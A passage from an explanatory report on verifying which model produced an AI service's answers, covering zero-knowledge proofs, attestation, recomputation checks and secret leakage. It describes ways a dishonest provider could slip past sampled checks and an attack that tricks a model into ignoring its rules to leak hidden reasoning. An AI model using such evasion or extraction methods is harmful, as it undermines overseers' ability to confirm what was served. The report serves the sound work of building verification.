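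The verifier does not have to take part in the exchange. In the Fiat–Shamir transform, the prover derives each "random" choice by hashing everything sent up to that point. Changing an earlier message changes all the later choices, so the prover can't plan a false message around them. The exchange becomes a file that anyone can check later.

### FlashProve and its predecessors

Two earlier systems showed that proofs of language models were possible. According to *Sable*, zkLLM (2024) produced proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes each. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, proved the much smaller GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, argue that neither was complete, because zkLLM concentrated on particular parts of the computation and zkGPT proved only a single token. DeepProve covers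 every token of a reply, proving about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Google's Gemma 3. Checking a proof takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

FlashProve applies these ideas to a far larger model. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. They tested it on a version of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, that a third party had compressed to four bits per weight. The model is a "mixture of experts", which uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, and the prover handles only those. According to Help Net Security, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. In a comparison by Anthropic, reported by Infobae, an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds.

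The speed depends on proving 24 requests at once. Merbaum and colleagues cite FlashProve's own figure of 58.8 seconds to prove the next token after a 1,024-token prompt. A customer who wanted a proof immediately would therefore wait about a minute for it, then take about 20 seconds to check it.

FlashProve's overhead per graphics processor is about 72 times the computing of the ordinary service, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The ordinary service is vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on eight H100s. Ticong specifies that the comparison is with the time vLLM spends processing prompts. Writing a reply usually takes longer per token than reading a prompt, because the model produces the tokens one after another, so the overhead relative to a complete request with a long reply would probably be lower.

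The table compares FlashProve with *Sable*, which appeared at about the same time. Most of the FlashProve figures come from Help Net Security. The two teams used different models and graphics processors.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Main model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters, all in use |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
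| Proving time | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 requests | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| Size of proof | About 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to verify | 17 seconds on 24 threads, 21 seconds on one | 19 seconds on one processor core |
| Overhead | 72 to 94 times prompt processing in vLLM | 41 to 50 times Sable's own serving software |
| What a proof covers | One token by default, or every token under an optional policy | Every token, the random choices and the stopping point |
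| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token. It shows that the token is the committed model's top choice after the preceding text, but not that the model wrote that text. If a reply has 300 tokens and the proof covers only the last one, any model or person could have written the other 299. The optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than the model's top choice. Ticong reports that checking every reply token made no measurable difference to speed, so speed is not a reason to check only one.

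FlashProve also doesn't cover some things a customer might assume it does. *Sable* points out that it does not check random sampling, and that a reply the provider cut short still passes as a shorter reply. The limit of 1,024 tokens is a few pages of text at most, and it has to include any hidden prompt. The customer must also get the model's commitment from a trustworthy source, because a provider that supplied its own could commit to the cheaper model.

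*Sable* closes two of these gaps. Its statement includes the stopping rule, so a truncated reply fails the check. When the model picks tokens at random, the random numbers come from a seed that depends on the prompt, the commitment and a value the client chooses, so the provider cannot keep drawing until it gets a reply it prefers. At public rental prices, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

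### Which parts of FlashProve are formally verified?

A proof system is only as reliable as the software that checks its proofs. FlashProve's developers wrote mathematical proofs of completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. They also wrote a verifier in Lean and showed that it accepts only statements that their soundness theorem covers. This verifier is slow and serves as a reference. A faster C++ verifier, intended for everyday use, agreed with it on every test proof but has no formal guarantee.

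The prover has not been formally verified either. This matters little for soundness, since the verifier should reject a faulty prover's proofs. It matters more for secrecy, because the prover handles the weights and a programming error could expose them in a proof. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version of the protocol and the running code all agree, so people still have to compare them by hand. Infobae reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped optimise the system, and that the company therefore included statements for humans to audit.

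### The integer version is a different model

*Sable* cites FlashProve's measurements of how often the whole-number version of Llama 4 Maverick departs from a 16-bit floating-point version. Their top choices differed at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 per cent in another. If the differences are independent, then even at the lower rate fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. This fits the earlier comparison, in which no conventional reply matched throughout.

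*Sable* reports larger losses. The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B made the same top choice as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, was 8.3 per cent higher than the original's, compared with 0.7 per cent for a common 8-bit floating-point format. Using more precise numbers in part of the attention calculation would close about a third of this gap but add an estimated 30 to 68 per cent to the proving time.

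The losses were smaller on standard tests. On two newer Qwen3 models, the whole-number versions scored at most 1.6 percentage points below the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and at most 1.7 points below on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Conversion also changed how one model answered, which these scores do not show. The whole-number version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 mathematics answers in a step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. If conversion can change a model's style this much, a developer could not assume that the model would still refuse the same dangerous requests, and would have to repeat its safety tests on the whole-number version.

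Whole-number arithmetic need not always degrade a model so much. Merbaum and colleagues use it only for the matrix products and return to floating point between them, and the perplexity of their models changed by at most 0.2 per cent. In their system, the client's own computer does the steps between the products and checks the server's results with an adapted version of Freivalds' algorithm. The server does almost no extra work. A laptop that could not run Llama 4 received 7 to 15 verified tokens a second. But the client needs data computed from the weights, so this method works only for open-weight models. A developer with a secret model needs a proof that takes much more computation.

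Such a developer could serve the whole-number version to everyone, so that the proof covers what customers receive. Any loss of quality would then affect every customer, and the developer would need new serving software. When handling 32 requests at once, *Sable*'s serving software generated text at 79 per cent of the speed of a standard 8-bit system and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. These are early results from a small project, and a large developer could probably improve on them.

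The alternative is to keep the floating-point service and prove a looser statement, for instance that every token in the reply ranked fairly high in the whole-number model. If the statement is too strict, honest answers fail and the developer appears to have cheated, but if it is too loose, a cheaper model that writes plausible text may pass. Ticong notes that passing this kind of check does not establish how the text was generated.

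### Checking a sample of the real computation

A proof could avoid the whole-number version by checking parts of the floating-point run. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the server commit to its trace and then open entries along randomly chosen paths. In tests on an image-recognition network and Llama-2-7B, this reduced proving times from minutes to milliseconds. The verifier can no longer be certain about the whole computation, but has a good chance of noticing a large deviation.

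Song's FlashProve-Next, a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, applies a similar idea to secret models. The developer commits to the weights it actually serves and to a limit on the rounding error of each operation. The model then answers as usual, in floating point, while software records its intermediate values. After the reply, the prover commits to this record and proves randomly selected blocks of it. For each selected block, the proof recalculates the result from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output is within the error limit. Because each block starts from its own recorded inputs, rounding errors do not build up across blocks.

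By default, the design is only meant to catch a provider if at least half of the computation or half of the tokens break the rules. If half of the blocks are bad, the chance that 105 random draws miss all of them is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. The draws come from a hash, so a dishonest provider can make small changes and try again. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts, which leaves a chance of about 2⁻⁴¹ that any of them succeeds. The full proof makes three such sets of draws, 315 in total.

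A provider that sent the whole request to a cheaper model would fail because every block would be wrong, but one that replaced 49 per cent of the tokens in every reply could pass. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 10 per cent would require 2,073 draws and make the proof about 6.6 times as expensive. Song also describes a way to skip roughly 70 per cent of the work of processing a prompt without being detected, but excludes it as too exotic for a provider to use in practice. The shortcut's effect on answer quality has not been measured.

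The evidence for the error limits is encouraging. Song checked about 3.8 million recorded pieces of honest computation from five models, and none exceeded its limit. There is much less evidence about how much computation a proof would take for a frontier model. Proving an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, which has well under a hundredth of Llama 4 Maverick's parameters, took 450 seconds on a graphics processor. Larger tests covered only parts of the scheme or used reduced settings. If other researchers confirm that the design works, it would remove the strongest technical objection to proving answers from a commercial service, but for now it is a proposal with a partial prototype.

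### What does it cost to check a sample of answers?

At an overhead of 72 times, proving one random request in 1,000 adds about 7.2 per cent to the compute used for prompt processing, which is FlashProve's baseline. At the heavy-load overhead of 94 times, it adds 9.4 per cent. Both calculations assume that the chosen requests are of average length.

The number of checks a verifier needs depends on how common substitution is, and hardly at all on the size of the service. If another model answered 1 per cent of requests, 300 random checks would miss all of them with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. If it answered only 0.1 per cent, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks for the same confidence. A large service can therefore prove far fewer than one request in 1,000. At FlashProve's speed, 300 proofs of 1,024-token requests would take about 47 minutes on one H100. The verifier would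 download 5.6 GB and need about an hour and a half to check them. At *Sable*'s price for longer requests, 300 proofs would cost about $19.

These calculations assume that every substituted answer fails its check, but FlashProve's default does not ensure this. If a cheaper model chooses the same next token as the committed one 80 per cent of the time, a proof that covers one token would expose only one substitution in five, and the chance that 300 checks miss every substitution would rise from 5 to about 55 per cent. Checking every token largely solves this problem.

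The calculations also assume honest answers always pass. If 1 per cent of them fail because of rounding, 300 checks will produce about three failures, and the verifier cannot tell them from real substitutions. The whole-number version of the model therefore has to match the one in service for sampling to work.

Random checks across a whole service can also miss a customer the developer treats differently. If one customer sends one in every 10,000 requests, 300 checks will usually include none of hers, so she would need a sample of her own answers checked.

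Finally, the requests to be checked must be chosen after the answers are fixed, so that the developer cannot predict the choice. The developer could commit to the day's requests and answers in a Merkle tree, and only then learn which answers it must prove. It would have to keep the requests until the selection is made, and failure to supply a proof would have to count as a failed check.

The random choice should also come from outside the company. If it came from a hash of the developer's own records, a developer with a 5 per cent chance of escaping detection could keep adding meaningless entries and recomputing the selection until it missed every substitution, which would take about 20 attempts on average. Song allows for such retries by making many more draws, and also offers a version with outside randomness that needs 153 draws instead of 315 but accepts a higher chance of error. With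 only 300 answers to check, the verifier could supply the random value herself, or both sides could use a public source that neither controls.

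## What have developers put into use so far?

Customers of the largest AI services cannot yet request a check of this kind. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed the documentation for Anthropic's and OpenAI's services, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's AWS Bedrock as it stood on 22 May 2026. None of the four offered attestation through its API (the interface that other companies' software uses to send requests to a model) or zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers.

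Developers use some simpler methods. Anthropic and Google sign parts of their models' output, Anthropic also signs text that moves between its own systems, and Apple, Google and Meta use attestation to protect users' data. These methods help a company check its own systems or assure users that their data is private. They don't yet show a regulator that a developer has kept a safety commitment.

### Signatures on reasoning and internal traffic

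Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Anthropic and Google sign this reasoning in their commercial services. A customer's software often stores the conversation and sends it back with each new request, and the signature lets the developer's servers detect whether the reasoning was altered in between. Without this check, the model could continue from steps it had never produced. Google's Gemini 3 Pro rejects a request if a required signature is missing, and Anthropic's signatures also work when customers use its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud.

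In this arrangement the developer is both prover and verifier. Ansari points out that third parties cannot use the signatures to establish where the text came from. OpenAI's service checked that a model's requests to outside software had the right format, but did not sign them. Amazon's service kept an audit log without signing each entry.

Anthropic has gone further with its internal token traffic, all of which it now signs, according to the 19 October 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic reported that the signatures had already caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch", but gave no further details. This shows that the signatures can detect a real error, but one case is too little evidence to estimate how many errors they would miss.

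Signatures on internal traffic cannot detect every kind of tampering. Suppose one server runs the model and another passes the answer to the customer. If the first server signs its output, the second can check whether it changed on the way. But if an attacker has replaced the weights on the first server, that server will put a valid signature on the wrong model's output.

### Anthropic's prototype for checking weights

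Anthropic has built a prototype for this second problem. According to the same update, the prototype runs on production inference, the system that answers real requests, and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic considers the goal achieved. The update does not explain how the check works or give its error rate or the share of requests it covers, so outsiders have to rely on the company's claim that it works.

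According to *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, the company promised in February 2026 to start one to three ambitious security projects by 1 April. It chose two. The first was a small mock-up of how the company would operate under extreme security, for example on isolated networks. The second was a prototype of "provable inference", due on 30 September.

In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the first phase of the security mock-up from 15 May to 30 September because it wanted to use the resources for security improvements across many of its systems. The deadline for provable inference did not change, and the archive lists both projects as completed on 30 September.

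The prototype was meant to defend against intruders. Anthropic was concerned that very sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training, to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals. A reliable check on the weights would reduce this threat. Since Anthropic would be checking its own systems, the method would not need to hide the weights from the verifier, which makes the problem much easier than the one FlashProve addresses.

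In October, Anthropic also replaced the term "provable inference" with "inference verification". It explained that it wanted high assurance in the integrity of its token stream, and that the old term suggested a narrower approach than it thought necessary, since there are several ways to get that assurance. The new term fits an internal system better. A company can rely on its own logs and trusted machines, but a regulator who suspects the company cannot, so a check that satisfies Anthropic's security staff might not count as proof to anyone else.

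None of the five dated goals in the October roadmap is to open this check to outsiders. One goal is to build central records of all critical AI development activities by January 2027, and Anthropic could later commit to those records cryptographically. Another is a policy proposal, due on 15 December 2026, on independent evaluators who work inside AI companies with deeper access than outside testers usually have. Their work would be closer to an ordinary audit than to a cryptographic proof.

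### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets someone check a distant computer before trusting it with data. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from a laboratory at Stanford University, describes a chat system in which the user's computer is the verifier. The prover is a server with an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. In simplified form, the process has five steps:

1. The chip makers put secret keys into the processors during manufacture, and verifiers can obtain the matching public keys.
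2. When the server starts, the processor hashes the software that it loads into the protected area. This hash is called a measurement.
3. The server sends a signed report that contains the measurement and shows that both chips are genuine and running in their protected modes.
4. The user's computer checks the signatures and compares the measurement with a value that the system's developers have published.
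5. If everything matches, the user's computer sends encrypted messages that the server can decrypt only inside the protected area. Each message includes a number that the system uses only once, so an attacker cannot record an old message and send it again.

Many servers load their software in stages, and the chip combines the stages into one measurement. If the current measurement is m and the next piece of software is s, the chip replaces m with H(m, s) before s runs. A change at any stage therefore changes the final measurement. A malicious program can't remove the evidence that it was loaded, because the chip recorded it before it ran.

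The measurement is a hash, so the verifier learns little from it unless she knows which software it represents. It also covers only what the designers chose to include. If the server loads a model's weights from a separate file later, the report may identify the program but not the model. The attested program would then have to check the weights against a public commitment, such as the value h from the earlier example, and stop if they did not match.

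### Private clouds at Apple, Google and Meta

Several large companies already use attestation to protect the data that people send to AI services. *OpenPcc* (2026), a design for a similar system, explains that a provider that controls its servers can normally read every request, and that if it rents them from a cloud company, that company may also be able to examine their memory.

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. In its announcement, copied on the ComputerBase forum, Apple promised to publish every production version of the service's software. Before sending data to a server, a user's device automatically checks that the server attests to running software on the public list. Security researchers can study the listed software to see whether it protects the data. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*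 offers them tools for this work and rewards for reporting flaws.

Apple has since extended the service to Google's data centres, though Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* reports that the core security model is unchanged. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the company keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware used. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the software attestation relies on at least two independent vendors, so an attacker who stole one vendor's keys still could not forge a complete attestation.

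Apple has also published a report on its controls over the system that prepares servers for Private Cloud Compute, with a conventional audit by the accounting firm Ernst & Young (Apple, 2026). The report covers the year to 30 April 2026. The audit complements attestation, which can identify the software on a server but can't establish whether staff followed the right procedures when they installed it.

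Google's Private AI Compute, from November 2025, is a similar service for AI features that run in Google's cloud. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* quotes a Google document saying that the company compares attestations with "internal reference values". This seems to give outsiders less to check than Apple's public list. A match shows that a server is running software Google expects, but researchers who can't see the reference values can't tell which software that is.

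Meta's Private Processing provides AI features for WhatsApp, whose messages are encrypted so that Meta cannot normally read them. According to sysdesign-wiki, a reference site on software design, its main parts are protected hardware, attestation, a transparency log, a relay that hides where a request came from, and anonymous credentials, which let users show that they are entitled to the service without revealing who they are.

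All three systems support claims about privacy. The same tools could support some safety claims, since a device that won't connect to a server running unlisted software could also reject one running an untested model. But strong privacy can make other safety duties harder to meet. According to sysdesign-wiki, companies usually detect abuse by examining content, but with these systems they have to rely on metadata and on monitoring the machines from outside the protected area. Similarly, Anthropic offers many customers the option of having none of their data kept, but believes that extending this to everyone would "greatly hamper" its efforts to detect misuse.

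### Anthropic's Confidential Inference design

A design from June 2025 is one possible way to combine privacy with safety checks. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and the developer Anthropic, sets out principles and risks for running models on encrypted data. In an accompanying post, *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), Anthropic describes a version it was working on.

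In the design, a small trusted program called a loader decrypts each request, passes it to the AI chip and encrypts the result. The server's other software changes often, but it never handles the readable text, so errors in it should not expose the user's data. The loader accepts only programs signed by an internal Anthropic system, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. Anthropic could also encrypt the model's stored weights and decrypt them only in the loader.

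A separate key server holds the decryption keys. A security chip measures each stage as the loader's machine starts up, and the key server releases the keys only if the measurements show that the machine is running the approved code with its debugging features disabled. The key server is therefore the verifier in the basic design. Anthropic was also exploring arrangements in which other organisations would check the code and run their own key servers, and could withhold their keys from software they had not approved.

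The post also mentions that the loader might one day require a signature from a safety classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, before running the model. Screening every request would then be a technical requirement rather than only a promise. Outsiders could confirm that the requirement was in force if they could inspect the loader's code and check its attestation. The classifier could also screen requests without any employee reading them. As with the filter proofs discussed earlier, this would not show that the classifier makes good decisions.

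Anthropic called the work a sketch and said it was too early to predict what features might result. In May 2026, Ansari found no mention of confidential inference in the documentation for Anthropic's or OpenAI's services. Anthropic's February 2026 list of candidates for its ambitious security projects included a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout its research and development, but the company chose the two projects described above instead.

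The table sets this design beside the three private clouds.

| System | Status | What the attestation shows | Who checks it | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In use | The server runs publicly listed software | The user's device, while researchers inspect the software | User privacy |
| Google Private AI Compute | In use | The server runs software that Google expects | Google's systems, using internal reference values | User privacy |
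| Meta Private Processing | In use | The protected area runs software recorded in a log | The user's app | User privacy |
| Anthropic Confidential Inference | Research design | The machine runs the approved loader | A key server | User privacy and security of the weights |

### What limits protected hardware?

The first difficulty is scale. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that current systems are usually unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, needs 2 TB. That would fill 25 H100s with 80 GB of memory each, before counting the memory needed to process requests. The chips also exchange data constantly, so the system must protect the connections between them as well as the chips.

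Ansari is more optimistic and expects attested inference to be feasible within two to three years. He notes that Google and Amazon already rent out protected processors and that Nvidia has documented a confidential mode for its H100 and B200 chips. He attributes the absence of attested inference to companies' product decisions rather than missing technology. The two assessments partly concern different things, because Ansari asks whether the basic technology is in commercial use, while the workshop considered whether it can handle the largest models. A developer could therefore probably offer attestation for its smaller models before its largest ones.

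Apple's use of two vendors makes the verifier less dependent on any one chip maker, but the verifier must still trust the vendors. Researchers have extracted secrets from the protected areas of several manufacturers' chips, in some cases by physically tampering with the machine. Anthropic's design did not fully address physical attacks, because the methods for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not yet well established. The company planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure their buildings and the software that separates customers' machines.

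This weakness is more serious for proving compliance than for protecting against outside hackers. A developer that wants to hide a violation may own the building, employ the technicians and have months to work on the machine. A regulator might accept attestation from a company that would lose a great deal if an employee exposed tampering. Attestation would be weaker evidence if it came from a government that controlled its own data centre.

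### Recomputing an answer

A verifier can use recomputation, which means rerunning a request on a trusted machine, without relying on a protected chip in the developer's data centre. But the verifier cannot require identical text, because machines round numbers differently and can produce different text even when they run the same model correctly.

Usually the rounding doesn't affect the answer. But if the two best candidates for the next token have scores of 7.301 and 7.300, rounding can reverse their order. Mixture-of-experts models are also sensitive to rounding when they select which parts of the network process each token. If two parts are almost equally suitable, rounding can change which one is used, and the results may then diverge much more. Many services also choose tokens partly at random.

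In 2025, Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced DiFR ("divergence from reference"), a method that allows for these differences. The verifier gives her copy of the model the original prompt and reply, rather than generating a new reply, and checks at each position how close the returned token was to the one her copy would have chosen. The provider also shares its random seed, so that both machines use the same random numbers.

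Suppose a service chooses each token by adding a random number to each candidate's score and picking the highest total. The candidates "cat" and "dog" have scores of 2.0 and 1.5, and the random numbers are 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so an honest service returns "dog". Because of rounding, the verifier's machine might calculate 2.31 and 2.59, but "dog" still has the higher total. If the service had returned "cat", its total would be 0.28 too low, which is far more than rounding would normally explain. If the totals had been 2.600 and 2.601, either token would be plausible. The verifier combines these gaps over many tokens so that one rounding error does not make an honest provider fail the check.

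In the researchers' tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model from a copy compressed to four bits per weight. Given a random sample from each, DiFR rated the compressed one as more suspicious over 99.9 per cent of the time. A second version achieved the same result with only two tokens, but it compares short summaries of the model's internal values, which the provider has to record and send. The first version needs only the reply and the seed.

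TOPLOC, a method from the AI company Prime Intellect, also compares internal values. The provider records the largest of them in a compact form, and the verifier recomputes them and accepts small differences. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, while storing the values directly would take about 262,000. In its developers' tests, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms. Prime Intellect used it in 2025 while training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, to check work done on outside contributors' computers.

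These results are strong for the substitutions the researchers tried, but they are weaker evidence about a provider that knows the verifier's threshold and designs its changes to stay just below it. The verifier must also sample unpredictably, as with zero-knowledge proofs.

The verifier needs the model's weights. This was not a problem for INTELLECT-2, because contributors had to have the model to run it. It is also not a problem for a frontier developer checking its own servers. Anthropic's prototype could work this way, although the company has not disclosed its method. An outside regulator, however, would have to receive a copy of the weights or use a machine that the developer allowed to hold one.

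*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes the second option. Equipment on the network would record what the AI chips send and receive, and the developer would commit to these records. A verification system would then rerun a random sample on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to any outside network. This is the paper's tentative first choice, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative in case they mature. At the AViD workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that handles the differences between honest machines, and participants discussed how to log inputs and outputs securely for later checks. These are research efforts, and no frontier developer has announced that it lets outsiders recompute its answers.

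### Zero-knowledge proofs are still at the research stage

FlashProve is the most advanced system that a frontier developer has released for proving answers to outsiders. Anthropic published it on 2 November 2026 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify the code. Ticong reports that the code repository describes it as an unmaintained research artifact and that Anthropic has announced no integration into its commercial services. UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, citing TechCrunch, adds that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory currently plans to deploy it. The article also says work on the system is continuing, so "unmaintained" may mean only that Anthropic does not promise to support the published code.

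Infobae lists four possible compliance uses that Anthropic has suggested. Independent evaluators could confirm that the model they tested is the one offered to the public, and regulators could enforce a rule that companies serve only approved models. The other two uses are detecting a compromised server and proving that a particular model carried out a security analysis. In a post quoted by PYMNTS, the company also wrote that such proofs could contribute to "verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements", which are limits on the speed of AI development. Anthropic has not committed itself to any of these uses.

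Attestable, a start-up that announced $20 million in initial funding in August 2026, is trying to sell similar proofs. According to noze, its system was limited to about 16,000 tokens and used whole numbers for the matrix products, and the company presented its speed measurements as early results. Infobae gives the reported speed as 53 to 77 tokens a second and notes that the company has not published its code. Without the code, other researchers cannot readily test these claims.

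Ansari rates zero-knowledge proofs as five to ten years from practical use, on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". He assigned the ratings himself. A second person independently rated seven of the twenty methods, agreeing with him on five and taking a more cautious view of the other two. FlashProve and *Sable* have since weakened one of his reasons for the forecast, that working demonstrations existed only for small models. His finding that none of the four services offered such proofs does not depend on the forecast.

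The review also covered commitments about test results, which were among the easiest to state precisely enough for a proof. Amazon, Google and OpenAI offered tools for evaluating models, but none of the tools signed the results. OpenAI had scheduled its tool to close on 30 November 2026.

### What have the other developers promised?

Anthropic is the only frontier developer discussed here with a public goal of tying outputs to a set of weights. It is unclear whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI has a comparable goal or has taken a public position on proving compliance cryptographically. Google's and Meta's private clouds show that both can operate attestation for large numbers of users, but they give little evidence of whether either would use it to prove a safety claim.

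Ansari's review is of limited help with this question because it did not cover Meta or xAI and relied on customer documentation, which seldom describes a company's internal security. Such a review could easily have missed Anthropic's signing of internal traffic, for instance, which became public only through the October update. Other developers may have similar systems they have not disclosed.

Developers may bring attestation to more frontier services to protect privacy before they do so to prove compliance. The LessWrong forum post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* gives a probability of about 70 per cent that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027. It argues that private clouds would also make model weights harder to steal, because the servers would decrypt them only inside the protected area. This is one person's forecast, and a private cloud would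 not by itself show users which model was answering them. But it would give both companies much of the equipment and software they would need to attest to a model's identity.

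## What secrets are at stake, and does a proof protect them?

Developers, customers and evaluators all have information they don't want the others to see. A zero-knowledge proof can keep a developer's secrets from a verifier, except what the statement being proved reveals. Such a proof doesn't help an evaluator who wants to hide her test from the developer.

### What each party wants to hide

Developers guard their weights most closely. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) explains that training takes an enormous amount of computing and that the resulting weights are central to a company's advantage over its rivals. Secrecy also matters for safety, because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

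The model's design is also valuable. Song lists what a proof for a commercial service should conceal besides the weights: the number and width of the layers, whether the model is a mixture of experts, the number format, the hidden prompts, the hidden reasoning and the values the model computes along the way. A rival who knew these details could copy choices that took many expensive experiments to find.

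Reasoning text is useful to rivals because they can train their own models on it. According to Snyk's *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google now return this text to users only in encrypted form. Researchers led by the ELLIS Institute Tübingen found a way around the encryption that worked at most providers. An attacker could trick a weaker model from the same provider into ignoring its rules, then give it an encrypted block from another conversation, and it would repeat the hidden reasoning word for word.

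A list of training data would show rivals which sources are worth having, and might invite copyright claims. The amount of computing used in training suggests what a model cost and how soon the next one might arrive. Song's design even avoids putting a serial number on each request, because customers could use it to work out how many requests other people had sent.

Customers want to protect the contents of their requests, such as medical records, contracts and source code. Evaluators want to protect their questions, since a developer that had seen them could train its model to pass. Some questions would also be dangerous to disclose. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions private evaluations that might contain sensitive or even classified data, and a good test of weapons knowledge includes the correct answers.

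Commercial services already disclose some of this. Song notes that they tell customers how many tokens a model used, including hidden reasoning tokens, so a proof that revealed the length of the reasoning would disclose nothing new. A fair assessment of a proof counts only what it reveals beyond what the service already reveals.

### What the statement gives away

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) illustrates zero knowledge with a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. A proof confirms that the program ran correctly without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Anyone who already knew that one of them was 2 can work out the other from the total, but this is not a failure of the proof system, because the total was part of the statement being proved.

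FlashProve's proofs reveal the model's architecture, since the verifier has to know which computation she is checking. Song's design puts the architecture inside the commitment, but the current version still reveals the rough dimensions of some models. The faster version of Song's prover also lacks a complete argument that its proofs are zero-knowledge.

A commitment can reveal information about a model even before the developer proves anything. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a scheme for proving how a developer trained a language model, the developer commits to the weights row by row. Because developers often round weights to a small range of values, an auditor could guess the contents of a row, compute the commitment for her guess and check whether it matches. She could find out this way, for example, whether a company had built its model on somebody else's open weights.

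The remedy is to mix a random number into each commitment, as the forecaster did with her election prediction. In *zkLLMPoT*, every possible row then fits the commitment equally well, so no amount of computing power would help the auditor. The developer has to keep the random numbers secret. If they leaked, outsiders could test guesses again, though proving a false statement would be no easier.

### Timing, size and missing proofs

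The time needed to make a proof can depend on the secret. *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation*, by the security firm Zellic, describes a case in Penumbra, a cryptocurrency that hides the amounts people spend. Making a proof took 341 or 334 milliseconds, depending on whether the amount was zero. Zellic considered an attack unlikely. FlashProve may have a similar weakness. Infobae reports Anthropic's warning that the time taken to make a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk the company did not address in this version.

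The size of a proof can also leak information, since a longer hidden prompt may produce a larger proof. Song makes all proofs the same size and releases them at fixed deadlines, even if they are ready early. This is wasteful because a short request has to wait as long as the longest one its category allows.

A missing proof can also reveal information about the model. Suppose that rounding errors prevent an honest provider from proving one response in 2²⁰, or about a million. An attacker who sends 2²⁰ requests has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^(2²⁰)). Whether a request fails depends on hidden values inside the model, so the attacker learns something about them from each failure. Announcing an outage whenever a proof fails wouldn't help, because the outage would reveal the same thing. Song instead sets error limits that honest computation should never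 exceed. If it does exceed them, the provider has to disclose the failure and then fix or withdraw that version of the model.

Under the strict definition of zero knowledge, even one such failure in a million breaks the guarantee. The commercial damage would probably be small, since a frontier model contains trillions of bits and an attacker could learn far more from a million ordinary answers. The failures matter more for enforcement. If a missing proof counts as a failed check, honest providers need a system that almost never fails. If it doesn't count, dishonest providers can easily blame a missing proof on a system failure.

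Batching can leak customers' data. *Sable* can prove several requests together, but its verifier needs to see every prompt and answer in the batch. A provider that combined requests from different customers would therefore reveal each customer's prompts and answers to the others. The verifier must also see any hidden prompt, because she checks the whole text.

### Why a commitment wears out

Every proof about a model's weights reveals a few entries from the same encoded list, and each entry gives away a little information. A verifier can collect these entries over many proofs.

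For example, the weights 3 and 2 define the line 3 + 2x, whose values at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4 give the coded list 5, 7, 9, 11. If a proof reveals the second value, the verifier learns that the line passes through 7 at x = 2, which is true of many lines. If a later proof reveals the fourth value, she can work out both weights. The line rises from 7 to 11 in two steps, so its slope is 2 and its value at x = 0 is 3.

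*Sable* does the same with much longer lists. It divides the weights into lists of up to 2²³ numbers (about 8.4 million) and codes each into a list twice as long. The coded list has 2²² groups of four numbers, and each proof opens 153 groups at random. After T proofs, someone who has kept them all has seen a fraction of about 1 − e^(−153T/2²²) of the coded list. Half the list is enough to recover every weight, and this takes

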